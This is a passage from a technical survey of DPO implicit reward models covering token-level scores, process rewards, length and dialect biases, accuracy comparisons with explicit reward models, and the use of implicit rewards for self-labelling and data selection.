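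A token's score tends to be less stable during training where the reference model is uncertain about the next token. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each token's score varied over the second half of training and compared this with the reference model's entropy at that position, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. The rank correlation was 0.86, and it was strongest for tokens with small scores and weaker for those with large ones. Where this entropy is high, a moderate score may be little more than noise.

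Their training method, Se-DPO, uses both quantities. A small network looks at the size of each token's score and at the reference model's entropy, and gives the token a weight in the DPO loss. The weights change as training proceeds. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, with labels from ArmoRM, the results were:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
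| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| DPO with token weights frozen early | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

All three benchmarks use a language model to judge answers. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 remained after a correction for length (38.2% to 47.4%), but the fall on MT-Bench is large. In a related run with different labels, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing and the humanities but only 3.9 on mathematics. Token scores evidently contain something that training can use, but better win rates do not show that the heavily weighted tokens are the ones annotators cared about. A high weight on a line break can also be reasonable. Zhao and colleagues saw this in poems, where line breaks are part of the form.

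### Scoring steps of reasoning

Mathematics allows a stricter test because people can check whether a particular step is wrong. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Process models normally need a label for every step, which is expensive. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the implicit reward makes those labels unnecessary, because a log-ratio reward trained on labels for whole solutions also provides a score for each step.

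Their argument rests on an identity for the sum of the token scores up to some point in the response:

$$\sum_{i \le t} \hat r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\, e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

The right side of the formula is an exponential average of the final implicit rewards over all the ways the reference model could complete the response. This average lies between the ordinary mean and the maximum. In the table above, a response that begins with "First" ends with a total of 0.49 nine times out of ten and −1.51 otherwise. The mean is 0.29, the maximum is 0.49 and the exponential average is 0.40, which equals the score of "First".

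Yuan and colleagues see an advantage in this middle position. The usual automatic way to label a step is to sample several continuations from it and check their answers. Counting the step as good if any continuation succeeds is too generous, while using the success rate is too harsh when the sampling model is weak.

The identity holds for any two language models, because its proof requires only that the policy's probabilities add up to 1. It guarantees only that a partial score predicts the model's own final implicit reward. For the partial score to predict correctness, the final reward must also accurately reflect whether the continuations that the reference model would write are correct, which no identity can guarantee.

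In the first experiments, Yuan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, checked the final answers and trained the same model on the results with four losses, including DPO's. To test each reward, they used it to pick the best of up to 64 solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. All four versions beat Yuan and colleagues' reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps by sampling continuations and needs about 39 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data did not improve the results further.

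The trained models were no less accurate at choosing solutions without the reference model. This fits the RewardBench results, where most DPO models scored no lower in Reasoning without their reference models. The trained models' skill at choosing solutions did not carry over to writing them, and the only version that improved at solving problems was the worst at choosing solutions.

Picking the best of many solutions is a lenient test of step scores, because a reward can do well by scoring only whole solutions accurately. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, therefore also tested on ProcessBench, which requires a model to find the faulty step in a solution. They argue that training constrains only the sum of the token scores. Many ways of dividing that sum among tokens fit the labels equally well, and the one training produces may reward formatting that happens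 to accompany correct answers.

Their remedy keeps the log-ratio but trains it so that, at every token, the average score so far predicts whether the finished solution was correct. They compared this prefix-trained reward with a DPO reward and with Q-RM, an explicit reward model that scores tokens. The left half of the table gives average accuracy when choosing among 4, 16 or 64 solutions, and the right half gives F1 scores on ProcessBench, where higher is better.

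| Base model | Choosing: DPO | Choosing: Q-RM | Choosing: prefix-trained | Finding errors: DPO | Finding errors: Q-RM | Finding errors: prefix-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26.3 | 27.1 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7 | 47.3 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 19.7 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

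The DPO reward chose solutions about as well as the others but was clearly worse at finding errors on most base models. The method of Yuan and colleagues was no better than DPO at finding errors, with F1 scores between 25.4 and 42.2. The prefix-trained reward is also a log-ratio of two language models, so the form of the reward does not explain the difference. Gao and colleagues say that what matters is what the ratio learns to represent.

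The weak scores may, however, partly reflect unfamiliar text, because the solutions in ProcessBench have a different format from the ones used in training. The gap on Qwen3 8B is also only about three points, which suggests that a stronger base model divides the reward more sensibly even when training does not require it. For locating errors, the score of the current step alone worked better than the running total, which fits the theory that a step's score measures the change the step brings about.

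Gao and colleagues also used the rewards in reinforcement learning, where misleading token scores can train the policy wrongly. The baseline used only a check of the final answer. One comparison method was PRIME, from Cui and colleagues, which keeps retraining an implicit process reward on outcome labels while the policy learns. The figures are average accuracies on five sets of mathematics problems.

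| Base model | Final answer only | PRIME | With DPO token scores | With prefix-trained scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 34.4 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

DPO token scores improved results on two base models and worsened them on two. PRIME improved results on both Qwen models but worsened them on both Llama models. Only the prefix-trained scores beat the baseline on every model, though by at most half a point on the Llama models. Token scores from ordinary DPO are good enough to suggest where to look in a response, but not to determine which step was wrong.

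### Changing one feature at a time

Shaping leaves the margin between two finished responses to the same prompt unchanged. One can therefore test whether the reward favours a feature by writing two versions of a response that differ only in that feature, scoring both and repeating this over many prompts. If the version with the feature consistently scores higher, the reward favours that feature. A related test is to change the prompt or both responses in a preference pair and check whether the reward still ranks the pair correctly.

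Both versions of the response must answer the same prompt. Edits that preserve meaning are a useful control, because paraphrasing alone changes the implicit reward.

### Length

Whether an implicit reward favours long responses depends partly on who wrote the extra text. If the reference model writes the next token, the expected score of that token is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

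which is never positive. Rafailov and colleagues use this equation to explain why chosen responses tend to lose probability in DPO. If the policy writes the token, the expected score is $+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is never negative. Padding a response with text typical of the reference model therefore tends to lower its reward, and padding it with text typical of the policy tends to raise it. With a divergence of 0.02 per token and a beta of 0.1, 200 tokens of reference-like padding would cost 0.4, as much as the whole margin in the earlier worked example. Text by a third model could push the reward either way.

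There is little direct evidence about length, and most of it comes from an audit by Zang and colleagues that included two DPO models. They measured effect size as the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. For longer and more detailed responses, the effect size was 0.77 for SOLAR 10.7B Instruct and a negligible 0.09 for Tulu 2 DPO 13B. Only two of the 21 explicit reward models with a scoring layer showed a significant drop, and the larger effect size was 0.40. Markdown formatting showed a similar pattern, with effect sizes of 0.91 for SOLAR, 0.08 for Tulu and at most 0.39 for the explicit models.

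SOLAR is thus atypical of DPO models and an outlier among all the models. Its result also depends on how Zang and colleagues scored it, because when they had no reference model for a DPO model, they used the policy's log-probability alone, which falls with nearly every added token. The SOLAR figures measure an implicit reward only if a reference model was available.

### Noise in the prompt

Zang and colleagues also made five changes to prompts that should not affect the ranking of responses: quotation marks for emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. Neither DPO model became significantly less confident under any of these changes, but 13 of the 21 explicit models did under at least one. The link alone had an effect size of 0.53 on one of those 13 models.

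The formula suggests that this happens because a stray link changes the input of both the policy and the reference model, so it affects the implicit reward only as far as the two react differently. An explicit reward model has no second model to offset the link's effect. With evidence from only two DPO models, this is still a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test on others.

### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) examined how 17 reward models treat African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They compared it with the variety usually treated as standard, which they call White Mainstream English. Five of the models were DPO models, and the other 12 were explicit reward models. They mainly used 1,843 RewardBench items without code, which they translated into African American Language using rules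 for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation. In earlier checks of the spelling rules, students who speak African American Language rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

The table below takes the results Mire and colleagues report for each model and averages them by type. The last three rows are effect sizes, and positive numbers mean a preference for the mainstream version.

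| Measure | 5 DPO models | 12 explicit models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original items | 72% | 80% |
| Change in accuracy after translation | −4 points | −4 points |
| Replies to a mainstream prompt | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Replies to an African American Language prompt | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Human-written texts without a prompt | −0.28 | 0.02 |

Both types of reward model lost about four points of accuracy, and the loss was significant for three of the five DPO models and nine of the 12 explicit models. Some of the reversals matter for safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", a DPO model named Matter 0.1 7B ranked a refusal above a reply that gave a PIN, but it reversed that ranking after the item was translated.

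All 17 models preferred a reply in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. This comparison is the most reliable one for implicit rewards because both replies answer the same prompt. The average effect size was smaller for DPO models, but that need not mean they are less biased, since noisier scores also shrink an effect size. Some of the preference may come from unusual spellings, such as "uploat" for "upload", more than from the dialect as people write it.

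The human-written texts, mostly tweets with translations into mainstream English, gave a different result. Four of the five DPO models preferred the African American Language version, and three of them had the strongest such preferences among all 17 models. Mire and colleagues also used a classifier to rate how closely each text matched African American Language. Every DPO model gave higher rewards to closer matches, while nine explicit reward models gave them lower rewards.

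The implicit reward may favour text in African American Language because of the dialect or because the text is shorter. The dialect can leave out words that mainstream English requires, as in "What my partner iPhone PIN?". If an implicit reward falls with each token of unfamiliar text, the shorter version gets a higher reward whatever its dialect. Comparing pairs of equal length would help to separate the two explanations.

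Two models from the Allen Institute for AI come closest to a controlled comparison of DPO with training an explicit reward model. Tulu 2 DPO 7B and an explicit reward model from the same project both learned from the UltraFeedback preference dataset, though the DPO model builds on Llama 2 and the explicit one on Llama 3. Both scored 72% on the original items, and they lost five and six points respectively after translation. For replies to African American Language prompts, the preference for mainstream English was 0.45 in the DPO model and 0.72 in the explicit one. Because both models show the bias, it more likely comes from the preference data or the pretrained models than from the log-ratio form of the DPO reward. Mire and colleagues found very little African American Language in the preference datasets they could inspect.

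## Measuring its accuracy against an explicit reward model

RewardBench compared released models that differed in base model, training data and tuning as well as in how they computed the reward, so its scores cannot show whether a log-ratio is less accurate than an added output layer. Testing that requires training both kinds of reward on the same preference pairs. In most such comparisons the explicit reward model is more accurate, especially on unfamiliar text, but on one benchmark the implicit reward is more accurate.

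### What a fair comparison requires

The implicit and explicit reward models should start from the same fine-tuned model and be trained on the same preference pairs. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the form of the reward or from the training settings.

Training settings are harder to match, because a learning rate that suits the explicit reward model may be wrong for the DPO model, and DPO also needs a value for beta. It is fairer to tune each model separately and compare the best versions. Several random seeds are also necessary, because chance alone can move accuracy by a few points.

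The test should include held-out pairs from the training dataset and pairs from other sources. Pairs from other sources better reflect how people use reward models, which is to score new responses from a policy that keeps changing.

### What accuracy leaves out

Reward accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margin. Misranking a pair by a small margin lowers accuracy as much as misranking it by a large one, so two rewards with equal accuracy can imply very different preference probabilities.

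Accuracy also depends on how close the two responses are in quality. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) broke down the accuracy of explicit reward models by annotators' confidence scores, which ran from 1 to 9. Their largest model was 79.5% accurate at score 1, 58.9% at 4, 58.1% at 6 and 76.5% at 9. They took 1 to mean very low confidence and found the high accuracy there surprising. But the data contain no 5, and accuracy falls steadily from both ends towards the middle, which suggests that 1 and 9 both mark a strong preference, for one summary or the other. If so, the model was more accurate on pairs with a clear winner, and testing only on such pairs could hide a difference between two reward models.

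### Inside and outside the training distribution

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, came closest to a fair comparison. They trained both kinds of reward model from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, with three seeds each. They tuned each kind separately on UltraFeedback and reused the settings elsewhere. The explicit model did best with one pass over the data, and DPO with two passes, a fifth of the learning rate and a beta of 0.03. For Gemma 7B, accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% across the reported settings for the explicit model and from 78.1% to 80.5% for DPO, so poor tuning would have hurt DPO more.

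Lin and colleagues used six preference datasets. People labelled the pairs in HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant), Chatbot Arena (answers from competing chat models), WebGPT (answers to questions, written using web pages) and a set of summaries. GPT-4 labelled the pairs in UltraFeedback and Nectar, which both cover a wide range of chat prompts. They trained on Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, then tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other five datasets.

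| Base model | Training data | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
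| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of runs. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy drops by a mean of 3% and a maximum of 7% outside the training distribution. The mean matches the table, where the implicit reward trails by an average of 2.8 points on the other datasets.

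The 90% figure probably counts each run's average over the five outside datasets, because the explicit model's lead was less consistent on individual datasets. In a breakdown for Gemma 2B, the explicit model was more accurate in 11 of 15 combinations of training and test data. Changing datasets lowered accuracy by about 10 points for the explicit model and 13 for the implicit reward, much more than the gap between the two. Some of that loss may come from differences between annotators rather than a failure to generalize. A new dataset has new annotators as well as new text, and a reward that has correctly learned one group's preferences will mispredict some of another's.

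Lin and colleagues therefore also tested prompt and response shifts separately, using Gemma 2B. For the prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same annotators labelling both sets. For the response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model under both shifts.

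The clearest exception was on RewardBench, where, with Gemma 2B trained on Arena, the implicit reward averaged 60.1% and the explicit model 56.3%. The gap was larger on Reasoning (73.6% against 62.0%). With HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback as the training data, the explicit model averaged 6 to 7 points higher than the implicit reward.

### Comparisons with shared settings

Huang and colleagues trained explicit reward models and DPO models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four seeds. Both kinds of model were trained with the same learning rate, batch size and order of examples, and DPO used a beta of 0.05. The implicit reward had lower validation accuracy than the explicit reward model at all three sizes.

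Huang and colleagues suspect several causes. The explicit model's loss applies only to the final token, while the DPO loss applies to every token. The DPO loss also contains beta. Finally, an output layer can easily produce a large change in reward, but DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to do the same.

They call the comparison fair because they matched the settings, but those settings may have held DPO back. They trained for one pass, and in Lin and colleagues' tuning runs DPO did best with two. The validation data also didn't test only familiar text, since its summaries came from 241 pairs of sources and the training data had 47. The result is therefore also consistent with a weakness that appears mainly on unfamiliar responses.

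Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained a reward model based on Mistral 7B, used it to relabel HH-RLHF and treated its preferences as the truth. This gave them the exact probability of every preference, which human labels cannot provide. They then trained implicit and explicit rewards on Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, using the same settings for both. The explicit reward was more accurate on responses that the language models had generated, and its probabilities were closer to the true ones.

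The result for probabilities is less secure than the one for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the implicit preference probability leaves out beta. With a beta of 0.1, this omission would turn a margin of 0.4 into 4 and a probability of 0.60 into 0.98, making the implicit reward look badly overconfident, but it could not change the accuracy. However, the true preferences came from an explicit reward model, which another explicit reward model may imitate more easily than an implicit reward can.

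### A benchmark of subtle errors

RM-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, gave the opposite result. In many preference datasets, a strong model wrote the better response and a weak model wrote the worse one, so a reward can succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. RM-Bench mostly avoids this by using GPT-4o to write both responses. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct answer. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and kept a correct one and an incorrect one. They then produced each answer in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting) and compared every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one.

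They tested explicit and DPO models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on one of four preference datasets:

| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | Policy's log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward model on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points. It was less accurate than the explicit model on all four when computed without the reference model, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference model is responsible for the advantage.

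Length probably explains much of the drop. The policy's log-probability alone favours short answers, and the detailed chat answers are about ten times as long as the concise ones. Preferring the shorter answer is right only when the incorrect answer is the long one, so accuracy ends up near 50% regardless of the model's knowledge.

Models with similar average scores can also have opposite biases. Tulu 2 DPO 13B and SOLAR 10.7B Instruct scored 63.8% and 64.8% overall. But Tulu scored 86.9% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 37.7% when the incorrect one did, while SOLAR scored 57.5% and 69.4%. They were the best DPO models on the benchmark but ranked 15th and 14th, behind 13 explicit reward models with a top score of 70.1%. Differences between training recipes can therefore easily outweigh the advantage seen in the matched comparison.

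### A benchmark of fit to the prompt

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (May 2026) tested whether a reward model can tell what kind of answer a particular user wants. Each of the 1,097 items has four responses to the same basic request, which differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, language models then wrote a more specific prompt that makes it the best choice of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a definition to use in legal documents and another for an explanation that would hold teenagers' attention. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

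Zhou and Li compared an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the Tulu 3 series, both built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure | Explicit | Implicit | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 62.68 | 55.38 | 50 |
| Picking the best of four | 39.26 | 31.07 | 25 |

The second row shows that pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure how often a reward ranks the right response first among several. A reward can get most pairs right and still seldom do this, because scoring a single wrong response higher is enough to fail. The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy got 70% of pairs right but picked the best of four responses only 49% of the time.

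The design removes any benefit from a general preference, such as one for long or formal answers. Each response is the right choice for one prompt and the wrong one for the other three, so a reward that ignored the prompt would score exactly 50% on pairs. The DPO model scored only slightly higher.

One possible reason is that the implicit reward measures only what DPO changed. If the fine-tuned model could already match its style to a request before DPO, the reference model also gives the fitting response a higher probability, and subtracting its log-probability removes that knowledge from the score. *RMGAP* also reports that a score computed from the token probabilities of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with no reference model, was 61.30% accurate on pairs. This supports the explanation but is only suggestive, because Qwen is a different model and the score gives early tokens more weight.

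### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Training | Tuning | Test | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Same data and base model | Separate | Held-out pairs | About equal |
| Lin and colleagues | Same data and base model | Separate | Other datasets | Explicit |
| Huang and colleagues | Same data and base model | Shared settings | Summaries from many new sources | Explicit |
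| Zhang and colleagues | Same data and base model | Shared settings | Newly generated responses | Explicit |
| Liu and colleagues | Same data and model series | By the models' developers | Subtle errors in mixed styles | Implicit |
| Zhou and Li | Same base model | By the models' developers | Fit to a specific request | Explicit |

The use of a reference model cannot explain the disagreement, because every implicit reward in this table was computed with one. Shared settings may have widened the accuracy gap in the two comparisons that used them, but Lin and colleagues found a gap even after tuning each model separately.

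Training data alone doesn't explain the difference in results either. With HH-RLHF, the DPO model scored 2 points higher than the explicit reward model on RM-Bench, while Lin and colleagues' implicit reward scored 7 points lower than the explicit one on RewardBench. Those two comparisons used different base models, and RM-Bench has only one model of each kind per dataset, with no repeated seeds. A 2-point lead could be due to chance, though four leads in the same direction are less likely to be.

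The kind of test probably matters most. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used six language models to train both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback. The implicit reward was usually less accurate than the explicit model when the responses were paraphrased or translated, but about as accurate or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Half of the RM-Bench score comes from mathematics and code. In Lin and colleagues' RewardBench tests, the implicit reward's best result was also on Reasoning, but only after training on Arena. With the other two training datasets, the explicit model did better on Reasoning, so this is only a tendency.

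The evidence favours an explicit reward model over an implicit one for ranking new chat responses, by about three points of accuracy in the best-controlled comparison. Both are worth testing on subjects far from the training data.

### Labelling new training data

A model trained with DPO can generate new responses, and any reward function can be used to rank them, producing preference pairs for another round of training. Using the implicit reward avoids having to train a second model or collect more labels.

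Lin and colleagues tested whether the gap in accuracy matters for this purpose. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, had it write eight responses to each of a new set of prompts, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

| Source of labels | After first DPO | After one more round | After two more rounds |
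|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Both kinds of label helped, but the explicit model's labels helped almost four times as much.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, had much more success with the implicit reward. Their method, DICE, samples 16 responses per prompt and again pairs the best with the worst, but it also subtracts a length penalty from the reward and mixes the new pairs with pairs from the original training data. They ran two rounds, starting from two models already trained with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

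| Training | Zephyr 7B beta | Llama 3 8B DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69 | 18.20 |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 4.96 | 21.04 |
| New pairs, with the model prompted to act as judge | 14.14 | 21.80 |
| New pairs, with the implicit reward (DICE) | 20.71 | 27.55 |

The length penalty was essential. Without it, the preferred responses in the new pairs were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Theory predicts a bias toward longer responses, because tokens the policy writes have a positive expected score. Chen and colleagues set the penalty so that the average difference in length was close to zero. When they left out both corrections, one round raised Zephyr's win rate by only 0.6 points, to 13.32. That is close to the 0.9 points that Lin and colleagues gained in their first round with the implicit reward. Length may therefore explain much of the apparent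 conflict between the two experiments.

It may seem odd that a model can improve by learning from its own judgements. An idealized case shows how it can. Suppose the first round of DPO reached the optimal policy $\pi_1$ for a reward $r$, the new labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same $r$, and the second round uses $\pi_1$ as its reference. Then

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}$$

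The second round has the same effect as halving beta, which in the earlier example with three responses raised the probability of the best one from 34% to 66%. The model learns nothing new about people's preferences, but it moves further in the direction the first round found. Errors in the reward grow in the same way, which is why a modest preference for length can become a serious problem. DICE differs from this ideal case because it always labels the top-scoring response as better and mixes in old data, but it has a similar limit, and Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

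Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels by their agreement with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of responses generated by Zephyr. The implicit reward agreed 69.8% of the time. An explicit reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and another trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6% of the time. They infer that the implicit reward has an advantage in judging its own model's output.

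However, the test pairs came from DICE's dataset, so each consisted of the responses that the length-corrected implicit reward had ranked highest and lowest out of 16. This selected pairs that the implicit reward scored unusually far apart, without selecting for the same gap in the explicit models' scores. Zhang and colleagues found the explicit reward more accurate on generated responses. A fair test would use random pairs of the model's responses.

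### Choosing which existing pairs to train on

The implicit reward can also help shrink a preference dataset. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used an existing DPO model and its reference model to compute the reward margin of every pair, then kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They reasoned that a pair with a small margin gets a larger weight in the DPO gradient, so a model should learn more from it.

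The selected pairs were used to train an explicit reward model based on Gemma 2 2B and, separately, to train a Tulu 3 model with DPO. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for the reward models and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the DPO models.

| Dataset | Reward model: selected 10% | Reward model: random 10% | Reward model: all data | DPO: selected 10% | DPO: random 10% | DPO: all data |
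|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data in every case. They matched or beat the full datasets for DPO, but did slightly worse for three of the four reward models. The largest loss was in Reasoning on Skywork, where accuracy fell from 83.5% with all the data to 61.4%. The DPO win over the full Skywork dataset is also less impressive because a random tenth beat the full dataset too.

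Selecting data reduces the total time by a smaller proportion than it reduces the training data. On Skywork, scoring all the pairs, selecting a tenth and running DPO on them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on all the pairs. The choice of scoring models made little difference, with three different pairs of scoring models leading to reward models that scored between 74.9% and 75.9% on RewardBench.

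Qi and colleagues rank the pairs by signed margin, which puts large negative margins first, but describe the selected pairs as borderline cases. If the implicit reward is less than 90% accurate on a dataset, more than a tenth of the pairs have negative margins, so the reward disagrees with the label on every pair in the selected tenth. Training on these pairs would be harmful if most of their labels were wrong. It worked better than training on random pairs, so many of the labels were probably right and the implicit reward wrong.

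## Why the implicit reward fails when the wording changes

An explicit reward model and an implicit one can start from the same network and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, yet rank reworded responses differently. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how each reward depends on wording. Training an explicit model changes its scores through the network's internal representation of a response, which largely reflects meaning. Training an implicit model also changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so a response that expresses a preferred idea in new words may gain no reward or even lose some.

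Paraphrasing and translation are examples of token-level shift, in which test responses mean much the same as training responses but use different tokens. In a domain shift, the subject changes, for instance from chat to mathematics.

### How one training step changes the reward of another response

At each position, a language model turns the text so far into a hidden representation, which is a vector $h$. The output matrix $U$ has one row $U_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The inner product of that row with $h$ is the token's raw score, and the model converts raw scores into probabilities:

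$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \langle U_v, h_{x,y_{<t}}\rangle - \log \sum_{a} e^{\langle U_a,\, h_{x,y_{<t}}\rangle}$$

In an explicit reward model, the output layer is a single vector $u$, and the reward is $\langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$.

To keep the mathematics manageable, Razin and colleagues hold the hidden representations fixed, so training changes only $u$ in the explicit model and only $U$ in the implicit one. Suppose the model takes one gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, on a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$. The explicit reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ then changes by

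$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\rangle$$

Here $g$ is the same weight on the training pair as in the DPO gradient. The other response gains reward if its representation aligns better with the chosen response's than with the rejected response's. The tokens matter only through the representation, so a response can gain reward even if it shares no words with the training data.

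For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the other response and a token in the training pair:

$$\Delta \hat r(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[\sum_{i,j} \rho_{ij}(y_w)\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<i}}, h_{x,y_{w,<j}}\rangle - \sum_{i,j} \rho_{ij}(y_l)\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<i}}, h_{x,y_{l,<j}}\rangle\Big]$$

The inner products again compare representations, but now each has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a training response $v$,

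$$\rho_{ij}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_i = v_j] - \pi(\bar y_i \mid x, v_{<j}) - \pi(v_j \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<i}) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<i})\,\pi(a \mid x, v_{<j})$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. When they are identical, the coefficient is always positive, and the implicit reward behaves much like the explicit one. When they differ, the coefficient can be negative, in which case similarity to the chosen response lowers the reward. This happens especially when each token would be likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

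A small example shows the effect. A prompt has four possible one-token answers, and the model takes one training step on a pair in which "Yes" is preferred to "No". The last column gives the change in each answer's reward, in units of $\eta g \beta^2 \lVert h_x \rVert^2$.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Coefficient with "Yes" | Coefficient with "No" | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
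| Yes | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.24 | +0.60 |
| Certainly | 0.3 | −0.44 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| No | 0.1 | −0.24 | 1.16 | −1.40 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.40 |

"Certainly" means the same as "Yes", but its reward falls because the four probabilities must add up to 1 and "Yes" now has a larger share. The reward for "Nope" falls by the same amount, so the step does not improve how the implicit reward ranks these two answers. In an explicit reward model, the reward for "Certainly" would rise if its representation were closer to that of "Yes" than to that of "No".

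### Why accuracy stays at 50% for unseen tokens

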